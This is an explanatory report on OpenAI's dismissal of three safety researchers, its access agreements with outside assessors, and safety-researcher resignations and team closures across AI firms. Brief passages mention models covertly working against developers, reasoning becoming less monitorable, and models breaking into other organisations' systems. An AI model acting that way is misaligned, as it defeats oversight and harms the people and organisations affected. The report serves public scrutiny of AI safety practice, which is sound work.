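### The reason OpenAI gave Wang

Unlike the other two cases, Wang's centers on an executive's email account rather than on METR or Greenblatt. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the account.

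By her account, the executive had given her access so that she could help with recruiting. Nearly a year before the dismissals, when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. The executive's messages kept arriving in her inbox, where they looked the same as hers. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes, asked IT again to remove the access, and did not share the contents.

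OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company "didn't have a problem with the access itself". The company thus accepts a large part of Wang's defence, and its complaint seems to be about how she used the access. Wang describes one mistake, whereas "repeatedly" implies a pattern. A log of the messages she opened could show which description is right, but with a merged inbox it might not show whether she opened them on purpose.

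If Wang's account is complete, her dismissal is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, which The Indian Express printed in full, that it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Nobody has publicly explained how a leak inquiry came to involve her inbox. The sensitive email may have concerned the subject of the leak, which would have given investigators an obvious reason to question her. Or they may already have been looking into her when they came across the access problem, as in the less innocent version of Ruth's case.

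### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's defence is stronger than its brief statements make it look. Somebody had apparently told a reporter about the design of its most advanced model, and any company would investigate that. Anthropic also keeps its model designs from METR, so OpenAI did not invent the idea that designs need special protection as a pretext for getting rid of critics.

The disappearing messages are a serious point in OpenAI's favour. When an employee discusses secret work with an outsider on an app that deletes the conversation, his employer will find it very hard to learn what he disclosed, and might reasonably stop trusting him for that reason alone. The deleted messages might equally have cleared him, and anyone who cares about security has an innocent reason to delete sensitive messages. But he is partly responsible for the missing record because he chose an unapproved channel.

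OpenAI had also tolerated a lot of criticism from these people. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, quotes a public post in which Korbak called himself "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had written, while employed at OpenAI, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The company chose Korbak to work with METR even though he wanted METR to have more access than it was getting. OpenAI's chief scientist shared the worry about monitorability. Wang backed the petition for a slowdown, but so did hundreds of other OpenAI employees.

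This history is consistent with the company's statement that debate there is "often spirited and highly critical" and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, but it does not rule out retaliation. Managers who tolerate an opinion on social media may still resent a colleague who presses for an outsider to see the company's records, particularly after that outsider's report caused a national scandal.

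### Applying the six signs

OpenAI knew of the concerns. The dismissals came about a month after METR's report and less than three weeks after the chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". However, the leak to The Information also came shortly before the dismissals, so the timing is weaker evidence of retaliation.

The leak explains why OpenAI opened an inquiry, but not whom the investigators chose to question or what happened to the others they called in. Investigators would be expected to question everyone who had known about the technique or had been in touch with Greenblatt, but the inquiry would look suspect if they began with the most outspoken safety researchers. The most useful comparison would be with a colleague who also used Signal with outsiders but had not argued about METR's access or opaque designs. If such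 a person kept their job, OpenAI would need to explain why it treated them differently. OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations, but nobody has said whether any of them use Signal to do it.

OpenAI's stated reason is too general to check. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once. It has not publicly named a document, a date or a rule. It may have good reason to keep these details from the public, but it has little reason to keep them from the people accused, who would already know what they had done. The three say none of them has received a written explanation of what information they are accused of mishandling.

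The further "breach of trust" is therefore the least satisfying part of OpenAI's defence. It may be real and serious enough to justify the dismissals on its own. The researchers mention a rumour about a "shared board-level memo". They say OpenAI never raised it with them, and they believe the rumour rests on a mistaken assumption. No one has confirmed that the memo is the further breach.

Security staff interviewed the three a week before the dismissals, which gave them some chance to respond. But the interviews were about Greenblatt and The Information, so they were of little use to the three if OpenAI then relied on other grounds to dismiss them.

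OpenAI's explanation has stayed broadly the same since 1 October, which makes it more credible, but it does not quite match Korbak's account. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, whereas Korbak says METR was the only reason he was given. Perhaps he has left something out, OpenAI told him only part of its case, or the other breaches concerned his colleagues. OpenAI may also have added reasons after the dismissals drew criticism, which would suggest a pretext, although it already claimed wider misconduct in its first response to the press.

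The signs of retaliation are mixed and do not apply equally to all three. Korbak and Balesni did their safety work through the same conversations that OpenAI treats as a breach, so without the messages it may be impossible to tell whether they were dismissed for the work or for the alleged breach. Wang's alleged offence had no obvious connection with her views, so a log could do more to settle her case. It could show either a pattern of snooping or only a single mistake that she reported herself.

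According to Mowshowitz, most outsiders who commented sided with the researchers. He thought this was reasonable given OpenAI's record, which includes the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner. That record is a good reason to ask OpenAI for evidence, but it can't show what Korbak or Balesni sent to Greenblatt.

### What OpenAI agreed with outside assessors

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to honour Altman's promise about outside assessors, keep its models monitorable, and protect open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR.

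OpenAI continued to work with METR. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They included METR, although it had by then hired Greenblatt, and Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found. The other two were Transluce, which will examine OpenAI's own safety tests, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

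The table compares these agreements with the one Anthropic made with METR a month earlier. The details for OpenAI come from thezvi and Mother Jones, and those for Anthropic come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| Arrangement | What the assessor examines | Access and main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may talk to |
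| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; pre-approved models, documents and researchers; no publication of results on internal-only models |
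| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with office space, company hardware and internal systems; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |

OpenAI's assessors will see material that outsiders rarely see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious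 first step.

The assessors still can't see everything an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She valued such conversations because employees can tell assessors what they are missing.

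The assessments are also narrow in scope. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing a developer's internal incidents and checking whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

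METR's terms at Anthropic come closer to what Altman promised. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic gives its other assessors less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, has the lowest of three planned tiers of access, which requires assessors to get the company's approval to publish. Reuters also reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and both choose who reviews them.

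Neither company's terms directly address Balesni's main worry, that a company could decide to make its next model's reasoning less readable. An assessor can measure how readable a model's reasoning is today, but that decision would be about the next model's architecture, which Anthropic keeps off limits and OpenAI may withhold from Apollo as intellectual property.

### How the researchers and OpenAI defend their positions on access

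Korbak wrote that Altman's phrase about employee-like access had been "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". Mowshowitz, who quotes all three researchers, reports that they consider the terms a retreat that makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. The researchers are well placed to judge what an assessor would need, but they have a grievance against the company. The published terms largely support their view on this point.

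OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedding assessors and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time". It also presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September, which called for independent assessments of safety controls. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that the agreements met that commitment, but noted that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's earlier, stronger commitment.

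Balesni's recollection suggests that OpenAI had started narrowing the terms before the dismissals, which the researchers had feared it would use as a pretext. He says that in the week he left, assessors were already negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and that he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already published its own principles for outside assessors on 22 September, one of which would give the company time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI would probably have offered limited terms even if it had dismissed no one.

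If so, the dispute over access was still going on when OpenAI dismissed two of the people who cared most about it. That gives OpenAI a possible motive to retaliate, though nobody has produced evidence that it did.

### Publishing what employees say

The rule about conversations with employees bears more directly on retaliation than any other part of the agreements. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

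Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week during training. Apollo might find the gap in the monitoring records and publish that finding. If the records are missing or unclear, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, readers will learn that the company would not confirm something, but not what the engineer said.

The rule exists for a sensible reason. People misremember things or talk confidently about systems they do not run, and readers could easily mistake a published remark from inside the company for established fact. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal also puts some pressure on OpenAI to confirm true statements.

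The rule could expose the person who spoke. OpenAI learns from a request for attestation that somebody mentioned the monitoring system, and if only a handful of approved staff have talked to Apollo, managers may guess who it was. Employees who are not on the approved list are in a worse position. If one of them contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and have a way to obtain company statements about things they learned informally. Neither option helps an employee who wants to speak without the company knowing. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would come closer to solving this problem.

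### Monitorability and open discussion

The researchers' other two requests are harder to check against what OpenAI has done. OpenAI wrote on 9 October that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", and pointed to its existing research. Apollo will test whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt at subversion. That could show whether the reasoning is becoming less readable, but the researchers wanted OpenAI and its rivals to hold off on developments that reduce monitorability further, for as long as they rely on it for safety.

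On open discussion, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside organisations, so that nobody has to guess what is allowed. The November agreements partly do this. An approved employee who talks to Apollo now has the company's permission, which is more protection than Korbak says he had. But OpenAI made the rules clearer by letting fewer people talk freely. The agreements also apply to these particular assessments, so they would not obviously cover someone in Balesni's position, who was trying to negotiate a commitment between companies.

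The three say that the dismissals have had a chilling effect. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or to raise safety concerns. Wang warned on X that anyone who did either "could be next, without being told why". These reports come from people with a stake in the dispute, and current employees had not commented publicly when thezvi reviewed the reactions in October. Their silence could reflect fear, but it could also mean that they thought the dismissals were justified or that their employer had told them not to discuss personnel matters.

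Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's agreement with the letter proves little, because the company would have expressed support for open discussion whatever it really thought. In his view, it needs to do something that requires a sacrifice or is otherwise credible to show staff that safety advocacy won't harm their careers, and an early test would be whether it sets clear rules on outside contacts. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that House Democrats wrote to the company about the dismissals.

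## Resignations and what departing researchers said

Korbak, Balesni and Wang lost their jobs, but other researchers resigned and publicly explained why. A resignation is rarely evidence of retaliation in itself, but people who resign have worked inside the company and may know how it treats those who object.

Departing researchers tend to make one or more of three claims. Some say their company, or the whole industry, is moving too fast for safety work to keep up. Some say objecting inside the company made no difference. A few say the company punished people who objected, and only this last claim is an allegation of retaliation. News coverage often fails to distinguish these claims. Jan Leike, for example, complained in 2024 about OpenAI's priorities, not about being punished.

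### Steven Adler

Adler worked at OpenAI for four years and led safety research and programmes for product launches. He left in late 2024 and announced his departure on X on 27 January 2025. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him calling the race towards artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI as capable as a person) "a very risky gamble". He wrote that no company had worked out how to keep such a system working towards human goals, and that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development".

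Adler's complaint was more about the industry than about OpenAI. He argued that even a company that wants to be careful has to hurry, because its rivals can cut corners to catch up. Nolan reports no complaint from Adler that OpenAI had ignored or punished him, and Adler wrote that he would miss many parts of his time there. Neither what he gave up by leaving nor any reply from OpenAI is public.

That same Monday, Sam Altman said he would bring forward some of OpenAI's releases in response to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had apparently matched the leading US models at a fraction of the cost. This fits Adler's argument, although an earlier release doesn't show that anyone skipped a test.

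### Tom Cunningham

Cunningham's departure did concern limits on publishing research. He was an economist on OpenAI's Economic Research team and co-authored work on how people use ChatGPT, according to *Tom Cunningham*, his staff page at the nonprofit METR, where he now works. He left OpenAI in September 2025. Four anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this contributed to at least two departures from the team, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* gives data on the jobs AI might replace as an example of such research.

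Cunningham wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. The message is more credible than a public post because its recipients knew the team's work and could have contradicted him. However, outsiders know of it only through WIRED's sources.

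OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and expanded its economic research, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. This doesn't really answer the complaint. The hiring seems to predate Cunningham's exit by almost a year, since Fortune (2024) called Ronnie Chatterji the new chief economist in October 2024. A team can also study more topics while publishing fewer unwelcome results. Briefly adds that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, urged the company to lead responsibly and "take agency for outcomes", which sounds more like a defence of being selective than a denial.

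Others had run into this problem before Cunningham. Fortune reports that Miles Brundage, who left in 2024, had similar trouble, and that Altman had earlier criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-authoring a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. In *AI Politics 13*, Saunders summarises another report, in which several anonymous sources said that OpenAI's lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had killed or sidelined research projects, including one on long-run economic forecasting and another on the environmental impact of AI. This fits Cunningham's account, but some of the sources may be the same people who spoke to WIRED.

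Blocking a paper can damage a researcher's career, so it could be an adverse action if managers did it because the author had raised a concern. The allegation in Cunningham's case is that OpenAI disliked what the research might show. Nobody has alleged that managers blocked it because Cunningham had raised a concern.

### Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig

Two researchers resigned within days of each other in February 2026, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted a letter to his colleagues on 9 February warning that "the world is in peril", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He was worried about AI, bioweapons and the state of the wider world, and planned to write, study poetry and move back to the UK to "become invisible", according to a news report reposted on libretechni.ca.

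CNN found only vague references to Anthropic in the letter. The closest to a criticism is Sharma's remark that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He may have meant that Anthropic set its principles aside under commercial pressure, but "our" could as easily refer to himself and his friends, or to people in general. He might have been vague because he had a duty of confidentiality or because he had no particular grievance. Either way, the letter is very weak evidence about how Anthropic treats objectors. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and pointed out that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards.

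Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, announced in a New York Times essay that she had resigned because of "deep reservations" about the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that users had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive. Advertising that drew on what they had said, she warned, could manipulate them "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

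Hitzig was objecting to a decision that OpenAI had announced, so readers can judge her argument without relying on her word. Her point about missing tools comes fairly close to a request for more testing, since it implies that OpenAI should learn to measure the risk before running the adverts. Neither CNN nor Entrepreneur reports any claim of reprisal or financial loss. OpenAI had not responded when CNN published its article.

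### Jacob Coxon

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew far more attention than the others. His posts on X on 8 September 2026 reached over 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Lichtenberg points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023.

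Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked on pretraining rather than safety. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a former colleague called him a "normal researcher", and a friend had once tried and failed to talk him out of pretraining by arguing that it was dangerous. He therefore had no long record as a campaigner, but he also had a less direct view of either company's safety testing than Adler or Sharma did.

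He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but were racing anyway because they trusted nobody else to build the technology safely. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes much of the thread, including his claim that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. He told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time".

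This is inside knowledge of what people believe, and Coxon did not claim more. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets. He also told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, so he is not a witness to any skipped test. He worried that the pressure to race would force the company to cut corners later. Someone inventing a case against a former employer would hardly volunteer that he had seen no such compromise, which makes the rest of his account more believable.

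Coxon raised his concerns with his bosses at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety role there. He decided against it because even safety work at Anthropic "felt like being complicit in the race", as quoted in Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. He apparently could have stayed in a different job, and he has not said that a manager sidelined him.

### What leaving cost Coxon

Employees often receive part of their pay as equity (shares or similar rights), which vests, or becomes theirs to keep, only after a set time. Coxon, who left Anthropic after four months, told Mills that employees there must stay at least six months before any equity vests. He may have lost a lot of money. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.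 The loss was not an adverse action, because Anthropic took nothing he had already earned.

Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he is sincere. Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies' warnings are advertising, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Coxon no longer had anything to gain from such advertising at Anthropic. He still owns equity in OpenAI and might profit from damage to a rival. However, he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic, and he suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would probably reduce the value of his shares.

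Coxon's sincerity doesn't show that he was right about the danger, and he had spent only four months at the company he was describing.

Some of Coxon's critics see his resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win global regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and only then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI colleague, told him he was making the right decision. Researchers at safety nonprofits then spread his posts. Their help may partly explain why so many people read the posts, but it has little bearing on what his colleagues at Anthropic were saying to each other.

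On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council at the invitation of its speaker, Julie Menin. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that he said humanity would "more likely than not" lose control to AI on its current path and called the companies "extremely reckless". The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that he wanted to slow the development of the most advanced models and thought the council's proposed "kill switch" for rogue systems would help only in the short term. "Reckless" is stronger language than he had used about Anthropic a month earlier, though it is consistent with what he told Mills if he thinks that taking part in the race is itself reckless. Neither report of the hearing has him describing an instance of Anthropic cutting corners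 or punishing a colleague.

### How companies and remaining colleagues replied

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published a detailed rebuttal of Coxon's thread in the days after it appeared. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. The more informative replies came from two people who still worked at Anthropic and, unlike Coxon, worked on safety.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct" about what staff believe. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. But he said Anthropic was "trying its best", and City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that he considered the risk from current models low. Hubinger thus confirmed the fear without endorsing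 the charge that Anthropic is irresponsible.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, came closer to supporting the charge. Writing in a personal capacity, he said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which supports Coxon's claim about what executives say in private.

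These replies are also modest evidence about retaliation. Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with a man who had just accused their employer of gambling with people's lives, and they evidently did not expect to lose their jobs. But both lead teams and would be hard to replace, so a junior researcher might have been more cautious.

At the New York hearing, council members asked OpenAI about the three dismissals. Morgan Dwyer, the company's head of policy development and operations, said she had not been involved in the decision and that OpenAI had "strong internal policies that protect against retaliation" for employees who report safety concerns. Her answer is evidence that the policies exist, but she couldn't say whether they were followed in the dismissals because she took no part in them.

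### Which claims the statements support

| Person | The company or industry moves too fast | Objecting had no effect | Objectors were punished | Known cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | Yes, mainly the industry | No claim reported | No claim reported | None reported |
| Cunningham | No claim reported | Partly; he found it hard to publish good research | No claim reported | None reported |
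| Sharma | Perhaps, but too vague to tell | Perhaps, but too vague to tell | No claim reported | None reported |
| Hitzig | Partly; adverts before anyone can measure the risk | No claim reported | No claim reported | None reported |
| Coxon | Yes, both companies | Partly; he raised concerns and then left | No claim reported | Unvested Anthropic equity |

The claim that companies are moving too fast has the most support, and not only from people who quit. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Nolan (2026). The number of signatures makes the worry hard to dismiss as the complaint of a few disgruntled people, though it doesn't show how fast companies should move.

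The evidence that objecting had no effect is weaker. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to such concerns. The companies were also reacting to incidents in which their own models had broken into other organisations' systems, so pressure from employees was at most part of the reason. That pressure did not stop the race employees were complaining about, and OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August.

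Quitting in public may work better than objecting in private. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that AI companies respond to critical staff because many people inside them want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear losing talent if employees decide they are "the bad guys". Within days of Coxon's posts, the leaders of rival companies agreed that it was time to slow down. But his exit came after a summer of alarming incidents, so it is hard to say how much of this was his doing. A company that fears losing talent might also treat critics well so that they stay, or it might want them gone before they persuade their colleagues.

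None of the five is reported to have said that their employer punished them or anyone else for objecting. This is mild evidence that they were not punished, particularly in the case of Coxon, who had a huge audience and had already given up his equity. It is much weaker evidence about their colleagues, because a researcher on one team may never hear why a manager passed over someone on another, and Coxon had not been at Anthropic long enough to see many disputes end.

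### Those who left without a statement

People who leave a company on good terms rarely publicise it, so public resignations make discontent look more common than it is. But some people with serious complaints say nothing, because they want another job in the industry or have promised to keep quiet. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, had not publicly criticised its approach to safety when Nolan wrote about Adler in January 2025. He may have been content, cautious or more interested in working on something else.

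Confidentiality also limits those who do speak. A researcher who can't describe an unreleased model has to rely on general statements about culture and speed, so even a well-founded complaint can sound vague.

News reports of a "wave" of departures can also mislead. In the week that Sharma and Hitzig resigned, two co-founders left xAI within 24 hours, and CNN counted at least five other xAI employees who had announced their exits over the past week. The co-founders' reasons were unclear, and xAI did not reply to CNN. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said a reorganisation had "required parting ways with some people", so some of those who left may not have resigned. Without knowing who left by choice and why, nobody can count these departures as protests, let alone as retaliation.

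## Safety teams that were dissolved or reorganised

CNN reported that Musk said xAI was reorganised in February 2026 to speed up growth. His remark doesn't show whether any of the people who left worked on safety. The six safety teams that Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI closed between 2022 and early 2026 are better documented, as is OpenAI's Preparedness team, which the company denies closing. The last column of the table lists whoever publicly took over the work.

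| Team | Closed | Size | Company's reason | Where members went | Owner of the work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning ethics, Twitter | November 2022 | Unclear | Heavy losses | Laid off, except one | None |
| Ethics and society, Microsoft | March 2023 | 7, down from about 30 | Company-wide job cuts | Laid off | Office of Responsible AI, in part |
| Responsible AI, Meta | November 2023 | Unclear | Moving staff closer to products | Mostly generative AI | No single owner |
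| Superalignment, OpenAI | May 2024 | About 25 | Folding it into wider research | Other OpenAI teams | John Schulman, until August 2024 |
| AGI Readiness, OpenAI | October 2024 | Unclear | None reported | Other OpenAI teams | Ronnie Chatterji, for economics only |
| Mission Alignment, OpenAI | February 2026 | 7 | Routine reorganisation | Other OpenAI teams | None |
| Preparedness, OpenAI | July 2026 (disputed) | Unclear | "Streamlining" | Subject leaders within OpenAI | Saachi Jain, head of safety |

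### Three explanations

A company might dissolve a safety team to punish its critics, to save money, or to move safety work into its product teams.

If a company closed a safety team to punish it, outspoken members should have fared worse than quiet ones, and the closure should have come soon after the team objected to something. If the company wanted to save money, teams unrelated to safety should have shrunk by a similar proportion at about the same time. If it wanted to integrate safety work into other teams, roughly as many people should have carried on that work with as much computing power, and one of them should still have been able to delay a release.

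These motives can overlap. A company that has to cut a tenth of its jobs still chooses which ones, and it may choose those of a team that has caused it trouble. Moving testers into another team can also weaken them, even if nobody intends it, because their new manager has a launch date to meet.

### Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Twitter's machine-learning ethics team studied whether the company's algorithms treated people fairly. In 2021 it published evidence that Twitter's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over black ones. Musk bought the company in October 2022 and about a week later laid off roughly half the staff, including all but one member of this team. He said Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day.

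The company's financial losses explain why Musk cut jobs, but not why he cut nearly all of this team when the company as a whole lost half its staff. He is unlikely to have been punishing the team, since he had only just arrived and it had criticised systems built under the previous management. He more likely thought the work unimportant, so the cuts harmed the work but were probably not retaliation.

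Microsoft's ethics and society team showed product designers how to apply the company's principles for responsible AI. Microsoft moved most of its 30 or so members elsewhere in October 2022, then laid off the remaining seven in March 2023 while cutting 10,000 jobs across the company. In a leaked recording of an October meeting about the move, an executive told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Perhaps the team had come to seem like an obstacle, although the transfers also look like integration and the layoffs like cost-cutting. The remark doesn't show that Microsoft punished anyone for a particular objection. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules that the team had helped designers follow.

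Meta's case is best described as integration. In November 2023 it moved most of its Responsible AI team to the group building generative AI products, and the rest to AI infrastructure. Meta has not published how many of them were still doing the same kind of work a year later, which is needed to judge whether the team's work continued.

### Superalignment and the promise of computing power

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute mostly means time on specialised chips called GPUs.

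OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured "to date" in July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's computing power grew fivefold, for example, the promised amount would be 4% of the new total. The compute was also promised for work on the problem in general, not just for the team. OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute.

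The schedule was unclear too. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team who said OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

Even so, all of Kahn's half-dozen sources said that the team never received anything close to 20%. It got a share of OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra GPU time between reviews, Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, routinely told it no. Others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make those decisions. The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

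If the promise meant a steady 5% a year, OpenAI should have provided about 4% of the July 2023 total by the time it closed the team ten months later. Kahn doesn't say how much the team received. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, gives a figure of 1–2% of compute but doesn't make clear whether that is a share of the 2023 total or of a later, larger one.

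OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. It had little reason to keep refusing requests from its main team, which was so far below the promised amount of compute, even if it was saving most of the compute for later or spending it on the same problem in other teams. The agreement among Kahn's sources is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI did not treat the promise as binding, although they were anonymous and may all have shared the team's disappointment.

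Whether the refusals were a punishment depends partly on when they began. Five sources said the compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted for the failed removal of Altman. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. The sources thought the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the problem had existed from the start.

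A team can lose influence without anyone wanting to punish it. If executives did want to punish Sutskever, his vote against Altman is a likelier reason than his requests for safety research. The best check on whether they singled out the safety team would be how often they refused other research teams' requests for GPUs in the same months, because if they refused everyone, OpenAI was short of GPUs.

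### The departures of Sutskever and Leike

Sutskever formally left in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation days later. OpenAI then told the remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. The closure itself is poor evidence of retaliation, because the two people OpenAI had most reason to punish had already left and the others kept their jobs.

Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But he also told OpenAI's employees that they could bring about the cultural change the company needed, and ended, "I am counting on you" (Goldman, 2024).

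Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work". According to Kahn, the approach they described put much more weight on testing models already in development than on theories about controlling future ones. OpenAI was answering complaints about a disbanded safety team partly by promising more testing. Its leaders could hold that view in good faith, since theories about systems that don't exist yet are hard to check. But researchers may learn little from tests of current models about how to control much more intelligent ones, which was the problem the team was set up to solve.

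OpenAI may have meant to spread the team's expertise through the company when it closed the team, but much of that expertise soon left. Consistent with the integration explanation, Fortune (2024) reported in May 2024 that many dozens of OpenAI employees still worked on AI safety. In August, John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic. That month, Fortune (2024) listed him with seven others who had left, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, who had all co-written the team's December paper. More than half of the employees focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left within a few months, according to Fortune's reporting as summarised by the newsletter Obsolete.

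### AGI Readiness and Miles Brundage's explanation

Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. He announced in October 2024 that he was leaving after more than six years and that OpenAI was disbanding his team.

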